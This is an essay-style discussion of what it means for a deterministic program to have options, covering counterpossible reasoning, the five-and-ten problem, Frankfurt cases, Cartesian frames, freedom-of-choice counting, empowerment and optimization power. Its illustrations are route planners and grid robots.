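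In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, including that the trip takes three seconds. The planner's score of −40 for the motorway is still a sensible estimate, and a planner with sensible estimates drives better than one with random ones. Salamon asked what makes such estimates good. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* raises the same question about an algorithm in a virtual world. The algorithm will select exactly one action, and the paper considers what "would happen" if it selected another.

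It is hard to make room for the other action by changing something else, as Schwarz shows in *The Mystery of Agency*. Jocasta believes that the world follows certain deterministic laws. When someone asks her whether it does, she says yes because she wants to tell the truth. Suppose she had said no. If we keep the past as it was, the laws must have failed, so her "no" would have been true. If we keep the laws, the whole past must have been different. Then, if the question had been whether some past event took place, "no" might have been the true answer. Either way, it is hard to explain why "yes" was the right choice.

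### Options that the program has not yet ruled out

One answer is that an option is an action the program has not ruled out while it is still computing. Yudkowsky (2008) illustrates this in *Possibility and Could-ness* with a simple planning program. Given a starting state and a set of actions, the program labels a state "reachable" if some chain of actions leads to it, and stops when it has labeled the goal. The basic actions get the label automatically, since the program would otherwise have nothing to search. Yudkowsky thinks that human brains run a similar procedure, and that people experience the label as the sense that "I could do that." In his view, they mistake the label for a feature of the world, and so conclude that determinism makes every action but one impossible.

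McCarthy (2002) takes a similar view in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*. The mechanism that chooses is deterministic, but it computes its choice using a non-deterministic theory, one that allows several actions.

*Initial Thoughts on Dissolving "Couldness"* argues that a program could not, in general, skip this stage by predicting its own choice. Suppose a subroutine always returned the program's eventual choice. The program could run it and then do something else, which would make the prediction false. The argument does not cover a program that always does what the subroutine predicts. But any prediction would come true in such a program, whether it was taking the ring road or driving into a ditch, so a correct prediction would not show that the choice was good.

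This answer explains how the motorway can be open for the planner and closed for an engineer who watched the same calculation yesterday. But an unfinished calculation isn't enough to give a program options. A calculator working out the last digit of 7 × 8 has not yet ruled out any of the ten digits, but nobody would say it has ten options. The planner differs from the calculator because it works out what would follow from taking each road, and the results determine which one it takes, whereas the calculator doesn't work out what would follow from displaying a 3. The answer also doesn't explain why −40 is a better estimate than −4, which is part of Salamon's puzzle.

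### What the program would do if the scores were different

Another answer is that "could" is short for "would, if". Yudkowsky recommends replacing "I could reach X" with "I could reach X by taking action Y, if I wanted". In this sense, a person could jump off a cliff if they chose to, even if it is physically impossible that they will jump because the state of their brain means they will never choose to.

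In this sense, the motorway is an option because the planner would take it if it scored highest. An engineer can check this by lowering the chance of heavy traffic to 0.2. The motorway then scores −28 and the ring road −32, so the car takes the motorway. A deterministic planner can do this because the test is just an ordinary run with different data. The calculator fails the test. It would display a 3 if someone entered 7 × 9, but it would not do so because the 3 had scored well.

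Phobias are a standard objection to the view that someone is able to do something if she would do it if she decided to. Many philosophers, following Keith Lehrer, think that someone with a severe fear of spiders cannot even decide to touch one. It may still be true that she would touch the spider *if* she decided to, even though she lacks the ability. Schwarz doubts that phobias work this way. He thinks touching the spider is still an option for her, but the fear gives it a very low utility.

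The two descriptions correspond to two planner designs. One gives every motorway a score of minus a million, and the other deletes motorways from the map before scoring begins. Both cars stay off motorways, but only the planner that scores motorways could have ranked one highest if its data had been different. So this answer lets us distinguish an option that a program rejects from one it never represents.

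The program's estimates depend on which facts it varies when it imagines a different choice. The planner would take the motorway only if its data made light traffic more likely. Suppose it reasoned backwards from this that if it takes the motorway, traffic must be light, so the trip will take 20 minutes. It would score the motorway at −20 and take it, even on a morning when heavy traffic is as likely as light. In a similar example from Schwarz, Jack can go to town by bus for £2 or hire a limousine for £2,000. He would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich, but that is no reason to hire it. We evaluate an option by reasoning forward to its effects, treating the choice as if it had no causes. The planner's −40 is a good estimate partly because the calculation changes which road the car is on and leaves the traffic as it was.

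### Options at the level of agents

Christian List argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024) that the options are real, but only at the level where we describe a system as an agent. In his account, a system has free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternative possibilities to choose from, and controls its actions through states such as beliefs and goals.

A computer can be described at several levels, from binary operations in logic gates up to the goals of its software. List says that what is possible at each level depends on the system's state *as described at that level*. Many different low-level states can correspond to one high-level state, so the high-level state can leave open what happens next even if each low-level state determines it.

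Suppose two roads tie at −35, and the planner breaks ties by checking whether its clock shows an odd or even number of microseconds. Both roads are consistent with a description of the planner's map, goal and scores, but only one is consistent with a description of every circuit, because that description includes the clock.

The example depends on the tie. On the original morning the scores are −40, −35 and −38, and anyone who knows them and the rule "take the highest" can deduce that the program will choose the ring road, without examining its circuits. List accepts that an agent with free will can be predictable, since it may have good reasons for what it does. He argues that such an agent still has other options because of how we explain behaviour. Explaining behaviour by beliefs and goals assumes that the agent faced several options, evaluated them in some way and chose on that basis.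 Questions about why something acted as it did usually assume alternatives too, as when people ask why a self-driving car drove through a junction rather than stopping. List takes it as evidence that a system has options if the best explanation of its behaviour assumes them, much as physicists believe in gravity because it explains so much.

The planner is a weak case for this argument, because its loop is so short that a programmer can explain its behaviour just as well by reading the code. List's account is also difficult to use in support of a threshold. He credits a system with options because it is best explained as an agent, so it would be circular to then call the system an agent *because* it has options. His account also requires less than the threshold claim does. He allows the evaluation to be fast and instinctive, so a system could have options in his sense without calculating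 a score for each.

### The five-and-ten problem

The planner can easily evaluate actions it will not take, but a program that reasons about its own behaviour may have trouble doing so. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, illustrates this with an agent that cares only about money and can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. The agent should obviously take the ten.

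Suppose the agent evaluates actions with conditional probabilities and is certain that it will take the five. To find the chance of getting $10 if it takes the ten, it has to divide the probability that it takes the ten and gets $10 by the probability that it takes the ten. Both are zero, so the conditional probability is undefined.

An agent that relies on logical proof does get an answer, but it can be wrong. One such agent has its own source code and that of its world, which offers a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill and pays out the value of the one the agent takes. The agent spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five I get *x* dollars, and if I take the ten I get *y* dollars", where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof of one in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. One would expect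 it to find no such proof.

But let *S* be the statement "If the agent takes the five it gets $5, and if it takes the ten it gets $0." Suppose *S* has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the five, because 5 is greater than 0. It then gets $5, so the first half of *S* is true. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the ten, and in classical logic an "if" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. So if *S* has a proof, *S* is true, and the agent can prove this from the two source codes.

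Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, does the rest. It holds that if one can prove that a proof of *S* would make *S* true, then one can prove *S* itself. Writing □*S* for "*S* is provable", this is

□(□*S* → *S*) → □*S*

So *S* does have a proof. An agent that searches for long enough finds it and takes the five.

*Embedded Agency* calls this a spurious proof. Every step is valid, but the statement that taking the ten leads to $0 is true only because the agent never takes it. Further thought does not correct the mistake, and neither does experience, since the agent never finds out what the ten would have paid.

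The example is slightly artificial because the agent above takes the ten by default. A fairer version searches for proofs about what both actions lead to, shortest first, and takes the better action according to the first one it finds. In the simple world it gets the ten, because the correct proof is very short. But spurious proofs can also be short, and they hardly get longer when the world becomes harder to predict. If the world pays the same amounts but calculates them in a more complicated way, the shortest proof will be spurious.

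Making the agent slightly uncertain does not reliably help either. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The agent concludes that going right would be a disaster, because it would be insane if it did. If that is its only reason for going left, its reasoning has gone wrong. A more promising method makes the agent occasionally take each action at random, so that it can learn over many similar choices what each one leads to.

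The route planner avoids the problem because its model contains travel times for each road but no information about which road it will take. The planner doesn't reason from facts about its own code. Schwarz recommends this as a general design for robots, in which the robot's database should record what each command is likely to cause, but not what causes the robot to issue it. He calls the resulting picture, in which choices come from outside the causal order, a useful fiction.

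The five-and-ten problem therefore does not show that deterministic programs lack options. The proof-searching agent goes wrong because it treats "if I take the ten" as a logical "if", which makes any statement beginning that way true when the agent does not take the ten. Salamon was asking for a general account of how to interpret the "if" instead. A planner can do without such an account if its model leaves out its own choice.

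### Does a pebble choose its path?

If a system had options whenever someone could *describe* it as comparing them, nearly everything would have options. A reader of Salamon's series made this objection with a pebble. Someone who knows the laws of physics can work out what it would mean for the pebble to do various things, give a score of zero to anything that breaks those laws, and describe the pebble as picking the option with the highest score. By this standard, everything would be a could/would/should algorithm.

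Another reader replied that the alternatives and their scores have to be physically represented in the system, as they are in a chess computer, where one could in principle observe them. The pebble's alternatives exist only in the mind of the person who describes it this way. The critic was willing to accept this distinction if someone could specify which observations would count as evidence that a system had considered alternatives, but expected the rules to be messier than Salamon had assumed.

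The route planner's representations are fairly easy to identify. Its memory lists each road with a number beside it. If an engineer changes the motorway's number from −40 to −30 just before the final comparison, the car takes the motorway, which shows that the program uses the number as a score. A pebble contains nothing that one could overwrite in this way. The check would be harder on a program that did not store its scores separately, because the representations would be harder to find, but such a program would still differ from a pebble in having them.

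Physical representation also gives the planner options, which the calculator lacked. The motorway is an option that the planner evaluates because its memory contains an entry for the motorway and it would act on that entry if the entry scored highest. Both conditions can hold even if the car could not have taken the motorway with everything else unchanged, and even if the motorway is closed.

### The power to refrain

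A route planner with only one road on its map would still score that road and choose it. But changing the score would not change the choice, because there would be no other score to compare it with. The score can affect the choice only if there is a second option, which could be staying at home.

Some philosophers think that being able to do something or not do it is basic to agency. In 2013 Maria Alvarez characterised human agency as a "two-way power", which a person can exercise or refrain from exercising. Sugar has only a one-way power to dissolve, since it cannot fail to dissolve once it is in water. Helen Steward, in her 2012 book *A Metaphysics for Freedom*, argues that agents, including many animals, settle what happens at the time they act. If earlier events had already settled it, the agent would have nothing left to settle, so she concludes that agency itself is incompatible with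 determinism.

On Steward's view the route planner is not an agent, and adding roads to its map could not make it one. A random number generator would not help either, because we don't think of our choices as chance events. Schwarz agrees that the way we think about action presupposes choices that are neither determined nor random, but unlike Steward, he has no hope that such choices exist.

Someone who wants to allow for deterministic agents can interpret the power to refrain conditionally, so that the planner has this power if it would have stayed at home had staying scored higher. The condition has to mention the score. Otherwise a thermostat would also have the power to refrain, because it would have left the heating off if the room had been warmer.

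Even if the two-way view is right, it supports only part of the threshold claim. A person can refrain from something on a whim, without comparing acting with not acting. The view therefore requires an agent to have two options, but not to evaluate both.

### Frankfurt's case against real alternatives

In 1969 Harry Frankfurt argued that a person can be morally responsible for something he could not have avoided doing. In his best-known example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain act and can make him do it, but will step in only if he sees that Jones is about to decide otherwise. Jones decides on his own to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he acted for his own reasons, as he would have if Black had not been there. Frankfurt was writing about responsibility, but if the example works, it also counts against the view that acting requires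 an available alternative, since Jones surely acted.

Suppose a supervisor program monitors the route planner and will substitute the ring road if the planner is about to select the motorway. The planner selects the ring road anyway, so the supervisor never intervenes. The car could not have ended up on the motorway, but the planner still scored three roads and acted on the comparison, so it weighed alternatives in the full sense even though one of them was unavailable. Frankfurt's argument is therefore a problem only for someone who requires alternatives to be available, rather than just represented and evaluated.

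Some defenders of alternatives reply that Jones still has one, because he could have begun to decide differently and so caused Black to step in. The planner's equivalent would be a morning when the motorway scored highest before the supervisor replaced it. Robert Kane and David Widerker ask how Black can tell what Jones is about to decide. If earlier events guarantee the decision, they say, the example assumes that Jones can be responsible under determinism. If nothing guarantees it, Black may step in too late. A deterministic planner's supervisor would never be too late, because it could run a copy of the planner in advance. Kane would say that such a planner was never free, but his objection concerns freedom, and the planner would still have compared its options.

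Daniel Dennett gave the similar example of Martin Luther, who allegedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when he refused to renounce his criticism of the Church. We regard his refusal as his own free choice, although he seems to have been unable to act otherwise. List answers that Luther was able to renounce his criticism, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do. On this interpretation, Luther resembles the planner that keeps motorways on its map but gives them a score of minus a million.

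### What an agent with one option looks like

A mathematical framework shows what an agent loses when it has only one option. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, define a frame over a set of possible worlds *W* as a triple *C* = (*A*, *E*, ·). *A* is the set of the agent's options, *E* is the set of states of the environment, and the function · assigns a world in *W* to each pair of an option and a state. A frame is thus a decision table without probabilities or utilities. Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* gives the example of someone who chooses whether to carry an umbrella without knowing the weather:

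| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | Umbrella in rain | Umbrella in sun |
| No umbrella | No umbrella in rain | No umbrella in sun |

The agent can *ensure* a set of worlds if some row lies entirely inside the set, and *prevent* it if some row lies entirely outside. If it can do both, it *controls* the set. The person in this table controls whether she has an umbrella, because she has one in every world in the top row and in no world in the bottom row. She does not control whether it rains, since each row contains one rainy world and one sunny world.

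Garrabrant then describes a "powerless bystander" to the same events. Imagine a child whose father decides about the umbrella. From the child's point of view, the father's decision is part of the environment, so the frame has one row and four columns:

| | Rain, father packs it | Sun, father packs it | Rain, father leaves it | Sun, father leaves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go along | Umbrella in rain | Umbrella in sun | No umbrella in rain | No umbrella in sun |

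The child controls nothing, because controlling a set of worlds requires one row inside the set and another outside it, and the child has only one row. Oddly, the same child counts as able to observe everything. In this framework, an agent observes the weather if it can choose its option depending on the weather, and with only one option, every such plan is to take that option whatever the weather.

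Two rows are therefore the minimum for control, but they do not guarantee it. If two rows have identical entries, Garrabrant and colleagues treat them as the same act, so a robot with two buttons that do the same thing has one option. Even distinct rows can fail to give control. Garrabrant adds a third column to the umbrella table, in which a meteor hits the earth before the person is born. Both rows now contain the meteor world, so she can no longer ensure that she has an umbrella or that she goes without one. She can ensure only that if there is no meteor, she has an umbrella.

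Agents can also reduce their own options. In another example, a driver can take a seaside road, a highway or a country road. If she commits to not taking the country road, her frame shrinks to two rows. Committing to the highway alone would leave her with one row and, from then on, no control over the outcome.

The framework uses "agent" for whatever the rows belong to, including the bystander, without defining agency. It also assumes that the agent is free to choose, so it cannot explain how a deterministic program has more than one row. Since it contains no criterion, the rows are available options, whether or not anyone evaluates them. It does establish that control, in its sense, requires at least two genuinely different options.

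### Decisions and outward acts

The rows of a frame can be outward acts, such as driving on the motorway, but a program directly controls only its own output. Brian Hedden argued in 2012 that an agent's options are the decisions it can make, not the outward acts it hopes will follow.

Outward acts make poor options because an agent can be wrong about which of them it is able to perform. Schwarz explains this with a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, has three drugs for a patient with a minor skin condition. Drug A would relieve the symptoms. Of B and C, one would cure the patient and the other would kill him, but Jill does not know which is which. She should clearly give drug A. Suppose that someone has secretly put the deadly drug in A's packet and thrown the real drug A away. Jill can no longer give drug A, although nothing has changed from her point of view. Even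 giving *whatever is in A's packet* might be impossible, because the packet could be empty or she could have a seizure before she opened it. The only option she seems certain to have is deciding, or trying, to give the drug.

Jill's case also shows why a true description of an act may not be a usable option. One of the acts available to her would cure the patient. If "cure the patient" were on her list, it would beat drug A, but she would not know how to carry it out. The route planner has the same problem with "take whichever road is fastest today". That would take 20 minutes in light traffic and 38 in heavy traffic, for an expected utility of −29, which is better than any single road. But without live traffic data, the planner cannot tell which road that is. In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) proposes "virtual" options for rational agents and holds that options should contain no information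 the agent is unsure of, but enough detail to distinguish all the available acts.

His robot's processor can issue a command, X₂, which normally raises the left arm but presses it against the wall if there is one beside the robot. Suppose that raising the arm is worth 10, pressing it against a wall is worth −30, and stepping back first is worth 5, and that the chance of a wall is 0.2. A robot whose option is "raise the arm" scores it at 10 and goes ahead. A robot whose option is "issue X₂" scores it at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 2 and steps back. The first robot leaves the wall out of its calculation because "raise the arm" describes only the case where nothing is in the way.

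Commands can also fail, for example when the battery is low or when something like Frankfurt's Black intervenes inside the processor. One could add the option of *trying* to issue X₂, but the attempt might fail too, and so on without end. Schwarz suggests stopping at the commands and designing the robot to assume it can issue all of them. This is safe enough in practice, since a robot without power makes no choices.

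Suppose, finally, that someone cuts the cable between the route planner and the steering. The planner still scores three roads and issues the command for the ring road, but the car does not move. The planner has as many options as before if options are decisions, but if they are outward acts, none of the three roads is an option. In a frame whose worlds record only where the car is, the planner's three rows become identical and count as a single act, as the bystander's do. Adlam and colleagues, who require an agent to carry out its choices reliably, would presumably say that cutting the cable ends the planner's agency, even though it still compares the roads exactly as before.

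## How can a system's alternatives be counted?

If the cable between the route planner and the car is cut, the planner can still choose among three routes, but the car does the same thing whichever it chooses. The planner then has three options if we count its decisions, but only one if we count what happens to the car. Anyone who says that agency begins at a certain number of options, whether two or a hundred, therefore needs a rule for what counts as a separate option.

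### Angles, buttons and plans

A robot arm that can stop at any angle in a full circle has infinitely many options if every angle counts as one. It has 360 if we count whole degrees and 3,600 if we count tenths of a degree. If its job is to drop parcels into four bins, each covering a quarter of the circle, only four things can happen to a parcel. If agency required at least 1,000 options, the arm would qualify if we counted tenths of a degree but not if we counted whole degrees, even though the arm itself would be the same.

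Garrabrant and colleagues count two buttons that do the same thing as one act, but this works only after someone has decided which differences matter. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv asked whether turning a page with the left hand is a different action from turning it with the right. The results are the same if we look only at which page is visible afterwards, but they differ if we include what the reader feels and sees while turning the page. Similarly, if two buttons open the same gate but one uses a motor that draws more power, they are one option for someone who wants to get through the gate and two for someone who pays the electricity bill.

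When a system chooses among plans, the number of alternatives depends on whether one counts whole plans, first moves or end points. Suppose a robot on a large open grid makes ten moves, each to the north, south, east or west. It has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 plans but only four first moves. The plans end in only 121 different cells, because the order of the moves doesn't affect where the robot ends up. Going north and then east, for example, leads to the same cell as going east and then north.

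These plans are fixed lists of moves. If the robot can react to what it sees, it has far more of them. Suppose that before every move except the first, it sees whether a light is on or off. A complete plan must then give a move for each of 1,023 possible situations (one before the first move, two before the second, four before the third, and so on). There are 4¹⁰²³ such plans, a number with 616 digits, although the robot still has only four options for its first move.

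### A theorem that leaves only counting

Economists faced a related problem in measuring freedom of choice. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked when one set of options offers more freedom than another. They proved that the only rule satisfying three plausible axioms is to count the options in each set, a rule they called naive.

The theorem concerns menus, which are non-empty sets of options taken from a finite list. It assumes that every menu offers at least as much freedom as itself, and that if *A* offers at least as much as *B*, and *B* at least as much as *C*, then *A* offers at least as much as *C*. It does not assume that every pair of menus can be ranked. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, gives the axioms these names:

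- Simple anonymity: all menus with exactly one option offer the same freedom.
- Simple strict monotonicity: a menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- Simple independence: if an option *x* is in neither *A* nor *B*, then *A* offers at least as much freedom as *B* if and only if *A* with *x* added offers at least as much as *B* with *x* added.

The only ranking that satisfies all three is the one on which *A* offers at least as much freedom as *B* exactly when *A* has at least as many options as *B*.

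The proof is by induction on the size of the menus. Anonymity makes all menus of one option equal. Suppose that all menus of size *k* are equal, and take two menus *A* and *B* of size *k* + 1. If they share an option, removing it from both leaves two menus of size *k*. These are equal, and by independence they stay equal when we put the option back. If *A* and *B* share nothing, we replace one option *b* in *B* with an option *a* from *A*. The new menu shares *a* with *A*, so it is equal to *A*. It is also equal to *B*, because {*a*} and {*b*} are equal and, by independence, stay equal as we add the rest of *B* to each, one option at a time.

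So all menus of the same size offer equal freedom. By strict monotonicity, {*a*, *b*} offers more freedom than {*a*}. Adding the same options to both preserves this ranking, so an extra option always increases freedom. A larger menu must therefore offer more freedom than a smaller one, because it contains a menu of the smaller one's size.

### Near-duplicates and bad options

A choice between a train and a bus seems to offer more freedom than a choice between two buses that differ only in colour. The theorem ranks the two choices equally, but its independence axiom fails here. By anonymity, having only a train is equal to having only a red bus. Independence then requires the two menus to stay equal when a yellow bus is added to each. But the yellow bus gives the person with the train a new way to travel, while adding almost nothing for the person who already has a red bus.

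If the buses are exact duplicates, strict monotonicity fails as well, since a second identical bus adds no freedom. Weakening that axiom alone, so that an extra option may leave freedom unchanged but never reduces it, isn't enough. Foster shows that the other two axioms then allow only counting and a trivial ranking in which all menus are equal.

The bus example comes from the theory of choice, where Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer trace the problem to Gerard Debreu in 1960. A traveller may choose evenly between any two of the train and the two buses, but choose the train more often than either bus when all three are available. A standard model by Duncan Luce gives each option a fixed value and makes the chance of choosing it proportional to that value. Since the traveller chooses evenly within each pair, the model must give all three options equal values and predict that each is chosen a third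 of the time. Treating near-duplicates as separate options can therefore lead to wrong predictions about behaviour, as well as odd judgements about freedom.

Another criticism concerns the quality of the options. Three flooded roads hardly seem to offer as much freedom as three open ones, even though the number of options is the same. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, credits the economist Amartya Sen with developing the idea that a person's freedom depends on the value of the available alternatives. On this view, anonymity fails because a person whose only road is flooded has less freedom than a person whose only road is open. Strict monotonicity is also doubtful, since it counts adding a flooded road as a gain.

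One could instead rank menus by their best option, but then the number of options would not matter. In *Freedom of Choice*, a lecture given before the theorem appeared, Sen (1987) pointed out that, oddly, consumers who lost every option except their favourite would count as just as well off as before if freedom were valued only for what it helps people get. He distinguished how much freedom a person has from how much that freedom contributes to their well-being, so a person can lose freedom even if their choice stays the same.

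*A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* defends five conditions on the value of freedom of choice but argues that they cannot all hold. One is that adding an option never makes freedom of choice less valuable. Another is that adding an option that every rational person would rank below the rest doesn't make freedom of choice more valuable. People do seem to rely on counting when they judge freedom, however. In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira et al. asked participants in several countries to compare sets of options. A large majority used rules based on size to judge freedom, but the rules participants used to judge welfare varied considerably.

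### What carries over to agency

The theorem is about freedom of choice and does not define an agent. It ranks available options, and its axioms include neither a criterion nor any process of comparing. It also starts from a list of distinct options, so we cannot use it to determine whether the robot arm has four options or 3,600.

The objections to counting do apply to a numerical threshold for agency. Such a threshold depends only on the number of options, so it gives a second bus the same weight as a train and a flooded road the same weight as an open one. Giving near-duplicates less weight requires measuring how different the options are as well as counting them.

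Foster proves another result that bears on where a threshold could lie. He weakens strict monotonicity as before and keeps only half of independence, so adding the same option to two menus preserves their order but removing it may not. The rankings that satisfy anonymity and these weaker axioms count options up to some ceiling and ignore any beyond it. If the ceiling is two, there are only two classes of menu, those with one option and those with more, which matches the claim that agency begins with two options.

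A cutoff at 100 options does not produce one of these rankings. Menus of 98 and 99 options would rank equally because both fall below the cutoff, but adding the same new option to each would bring only the larger menu up to it. A defender of the cutoff could answer that axioms written for freedom need not apply to agency, but would still have to explain why the hundredth option matters more than the ninety-ninth.

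### Empowerment

Klyubin and colleagues proposed a measure called empowerment, which counts the results a system can bring about instead of its actions. It measures how much an agent could influence what its own sensor will show later. They summarised the advice to maximise empowerment as "everything else being equal, keep your options open".

Let *A* be a sequence of *n* actions and *S* the sensor reading after the last of them. Empowerment is

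𝔈 = max I(*A*; *S*), where I(*A*; *S*) = H(*S*) − H(*S* | *A*)

and the maximum is over all probability distributions on the action sequences. H(*S*) is the entropy of the reading, the uncertainty about it in bits. H(*S* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows which actions the agent took. The difference, called mutual information, is the amount that the reading reveals about the actions. Its maximum is known as the channel capacity, because the same formula gives the most information that a sender can reliably transmit over a noisy telephone line.

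The formula becomes much simpler if each action sequence has exactly one result. As Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain, knowing the actions then removes all uncertainty, so H(*S* | *A*) = 0. H(*S*) is largest when every reachable reading is equally likely, which gives

𝔈 = log₂ (number of distinguishable states the system can reach)

Suppose a robot on a grid can stay put or move one cell north, south, east or west. If it walks into a wall, it stays where it is. Its sensor shows which cell it is in. The table gives its empowerment for one move and for two.

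| Starting cell | Reachable in one move | Empowerment | Reachable in two moves | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, far from any wall | 5 cells | 2.32 bits | 13 cells | 3.70 bits |
| Beside one wall | 4 cells | 2.00 bits | 9 cells | 3.17 bits |
| Corner | 3 cells | 1.58 bits | 6 cells | 2.58 bits |

The robot has the same five commands in every cell. In the corner, two of them run into walls and have the same result as staying put, so they add no alternatives. Klyubin and colleagues call actions with the same result one "logical action", unless other differences matter, such as the resources each one uses. Two buttons that open the same gate are one logical action if the sensor shows only the gate.

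Noise can make the count fractional. Suppose a robot has one button for left and one for right, and each sends it the wrong way a tenth of the time. Its empowerment is about 0.53 bits, which is equivalent to having 2^0.53, or roughly 1.4, reliable options. If each button sent it the wrong way half the time, the buttons would have no influence on its direction and its empowerment would be zero.

Noise also solves the problem of the arm that can stop at any angle. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), the calculation for continuous actions adds noise to the sensor, which keeps the capacity finite. If the sensor can be wrong by up to half a degree either way, with every error in that range equally likely, the arm's empowerment is log₂ 360, or about 8.5 bits. With errors of up to five degrees, it falls to log₂ 36, or about 5.2 bits.

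An early experiment shows how little the number of actions can matter. Klyubin and colleagues simulated an agent on a grid whose sensor had 16 possible readings, each giving a rough direction to a signal source. They used an evolutionary algorithm to choose up to ten actions for the agent, with a small penalty to discourage unnecessary ones. Near the source, four actions were enough to produce any of the 16 readings after four steps, or 4 bits. Ten actions would have given 10,000 sequences instead of 256, but still no more than 4 bits. Farther away, the agent could not travel far enough to change the direction much, and two or three actions gave it about 2.8 bits, equivalent to seven readings.

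The result still depends on the choice of sensor and on how far ahead one looks. If the robot in the centre of the grid senses only its row, it can distinguish three results of a single move, and its empowerment falls to 1.58 bits, the same as in the corner. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats empowerment as a property of a system and its environment together, given a time horizon and a convention about resolution. The result also depends on whether the system can react along the way, as the robot with the light does. Salge and colleagues note that most calculations assume it cannot.

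### High empowerment without comparison

Empowerment measures what a system could do, not what it actually does. In the centre of the grid, a robot that always goes north has the same empowerment, 2.32 bits, as one that scores all five moves and takes the best, because the formula doesn't include how either robot chooses. Salge and colleagues say that empowerment treats the controller as free to act, regardless of the strategy it follows. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) likewise describes the maximising behaviour as a way to score a situation, not a prediction of what a person will do.

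A system can also compare options while having no empowerment. The route planner with the cut steering cable still compares routes, but it has no empowerment if its sensor shows only where the car is.

Counting only the actions that a system would really take would not fix this, because the measure would then fail to distinguish a system that compares alternatives from one that does not. *Active Inference* (2026) observes that once an agent selects actions by optimising an objective, fewer distributions of actions remain available to it, so its empowerment shrinks. The robot that always goes north would then have zero bits, but so would a working route planner on a morning when its data make it take the ring road, because it too would do only one thing.

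*Active Inference* also distinguishes objective empowerment, the control a system could have, from subjective empowerment, the control it believes it has. If a robot in the corner has a map that leaves out the walls, its objective empowerment is 1.58 bits and its subjective empowerment is 2.32 bits. Subjective empowerment requires a model of what each action leads to, but a robot with such a model could still go north every time.

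A robot that seeks high empowerment may well compare alternatives. It could calculate the empowerment of each neighbouring cell and move to the one with the highest value. But evolution could also produce animals that behave as if they did this, without calculating their empowerment. Salge and colleagues propose only this weaker hypothesis for living things.

### Which counts depend on the describer

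The number of options available to a system depends partly on how someone describes it: how finely they divide its actions, how far ahead they look, whether they allow its plans to react to events, and which differences between results they count. Once those choices are made, the system and its surroundings fix the number. The robot in the corner cannot leave it in four directions, however someone describes the grid. Empowerment removes the need to divide up the actions because it counts only distinguishable results. Using the agent's own sensor to distinguish them makes the choice of results less arbitrary, although someone still has to decide where the agent ends and its surroundings begin.

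The number of evaluated options depends much more on the system. Suppose the robot arm's program simulates 50 angles, scores each and moves to the best one. It has evaluated 50 options whether an observer divides the circle into degrees or tenths of a degree, and an engineer could confirm this by logging the scores. Much the same is true of the number of represented options if the program stores a separate entry for each, as the route planner does with its roads.

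Even so, counting evaluations can require a decision about what counts as an option. Suppose each of the robot's ten moves has a score that depends only on its direction and starting cell, and a plan's score is the sum of its moves' scores. A slow program scores all 1,048,576 plans. A faster one works backwards from the last move and stores the best way to continue from each cell the robot might be in. The robot could be in one cell before the first move, four before the second, nine before the third, and so on up to 100 before the tenth, which makes 385 in all. With four moves from each, the faster program scores 1,540 moves, and it always finds a plan as good as the slow program's best. If agency required 10,000 evaluated options, the slow program would qualify, but the faster one would qualify only if we counted the plans it ruled out without scoring them individually.

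## What changes when a system considers more alternatives?

The two programs that planned the robot's ten moves found equally good plans, although the slow one calculated about 680 times as many scores. We therefore can't judge how well a system chooses from the number of evaluations alone. When the options are random, the relation is much simpler, and we can calculate how much each extra option helps.

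### The best of *n* random options

Suppose a program generates options at random, scores each one without error and takes the best. Each option is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. The program gets an average value of 0.5 if it generates one option and 0.67 if it generates two.

The best of *n* options is below some value *v* only if all *n* of them are below *v*, which has a probability of *v*ⁿ. The average value of the best option is therefore

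E(best of *n*) = ∫₀¹ *v* × *n* *v*ⁿ⁻¹ d*v* = *n* / (*n* + 1)

This average is 0.91 for ten options and 0.99 for a hundred. The *n*th option adds 1/(*n*(*n* + 1)) to it, so the second adds 0.167, the third 0.083 and the tenth 0.009. The eleventh through hundredth options together add 0.081, about half as much as the second.

The second option brings the largest single gain under any other distribution of values too, as long as the options are independent and their values vary. A new option helps only if it beats all the earlier ones, which becomes less likely as their number grows. This is weak support for the view that agency begins with two options, because the second option can add very little. If one molecule in a thousand cures a disease and the rest do nothing, a laboratory that tests one at random has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a cure. Testing a second raises the chance to 0.2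 per cent, and the hundredth adds almost as much as the second. The chance reaches 9.5 per cent after a hundred tests and 63 per cent after a thousand.

If comparison matters because it leads to better results, the first example supports a threshold of two options and the second supports requiring many. Neither example shows how many is enough, because the gains from adding options shrink smoothly after the second.

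### Optimization power in bits

Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure how good a result is in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). One counts the outcomes that are at least as good as the one the system achieved, and compares this with the number of possible outcomes:

optimization power = log₂ (possible outcomes / outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

A system that achieves the best of 1,024 possible outcomes scores log₂(1,024/1) = 10 bits. If it achieves the 32nd best, 32 outcomes are at least as good, so it scores log₂(1,024/32) = 5 bits.

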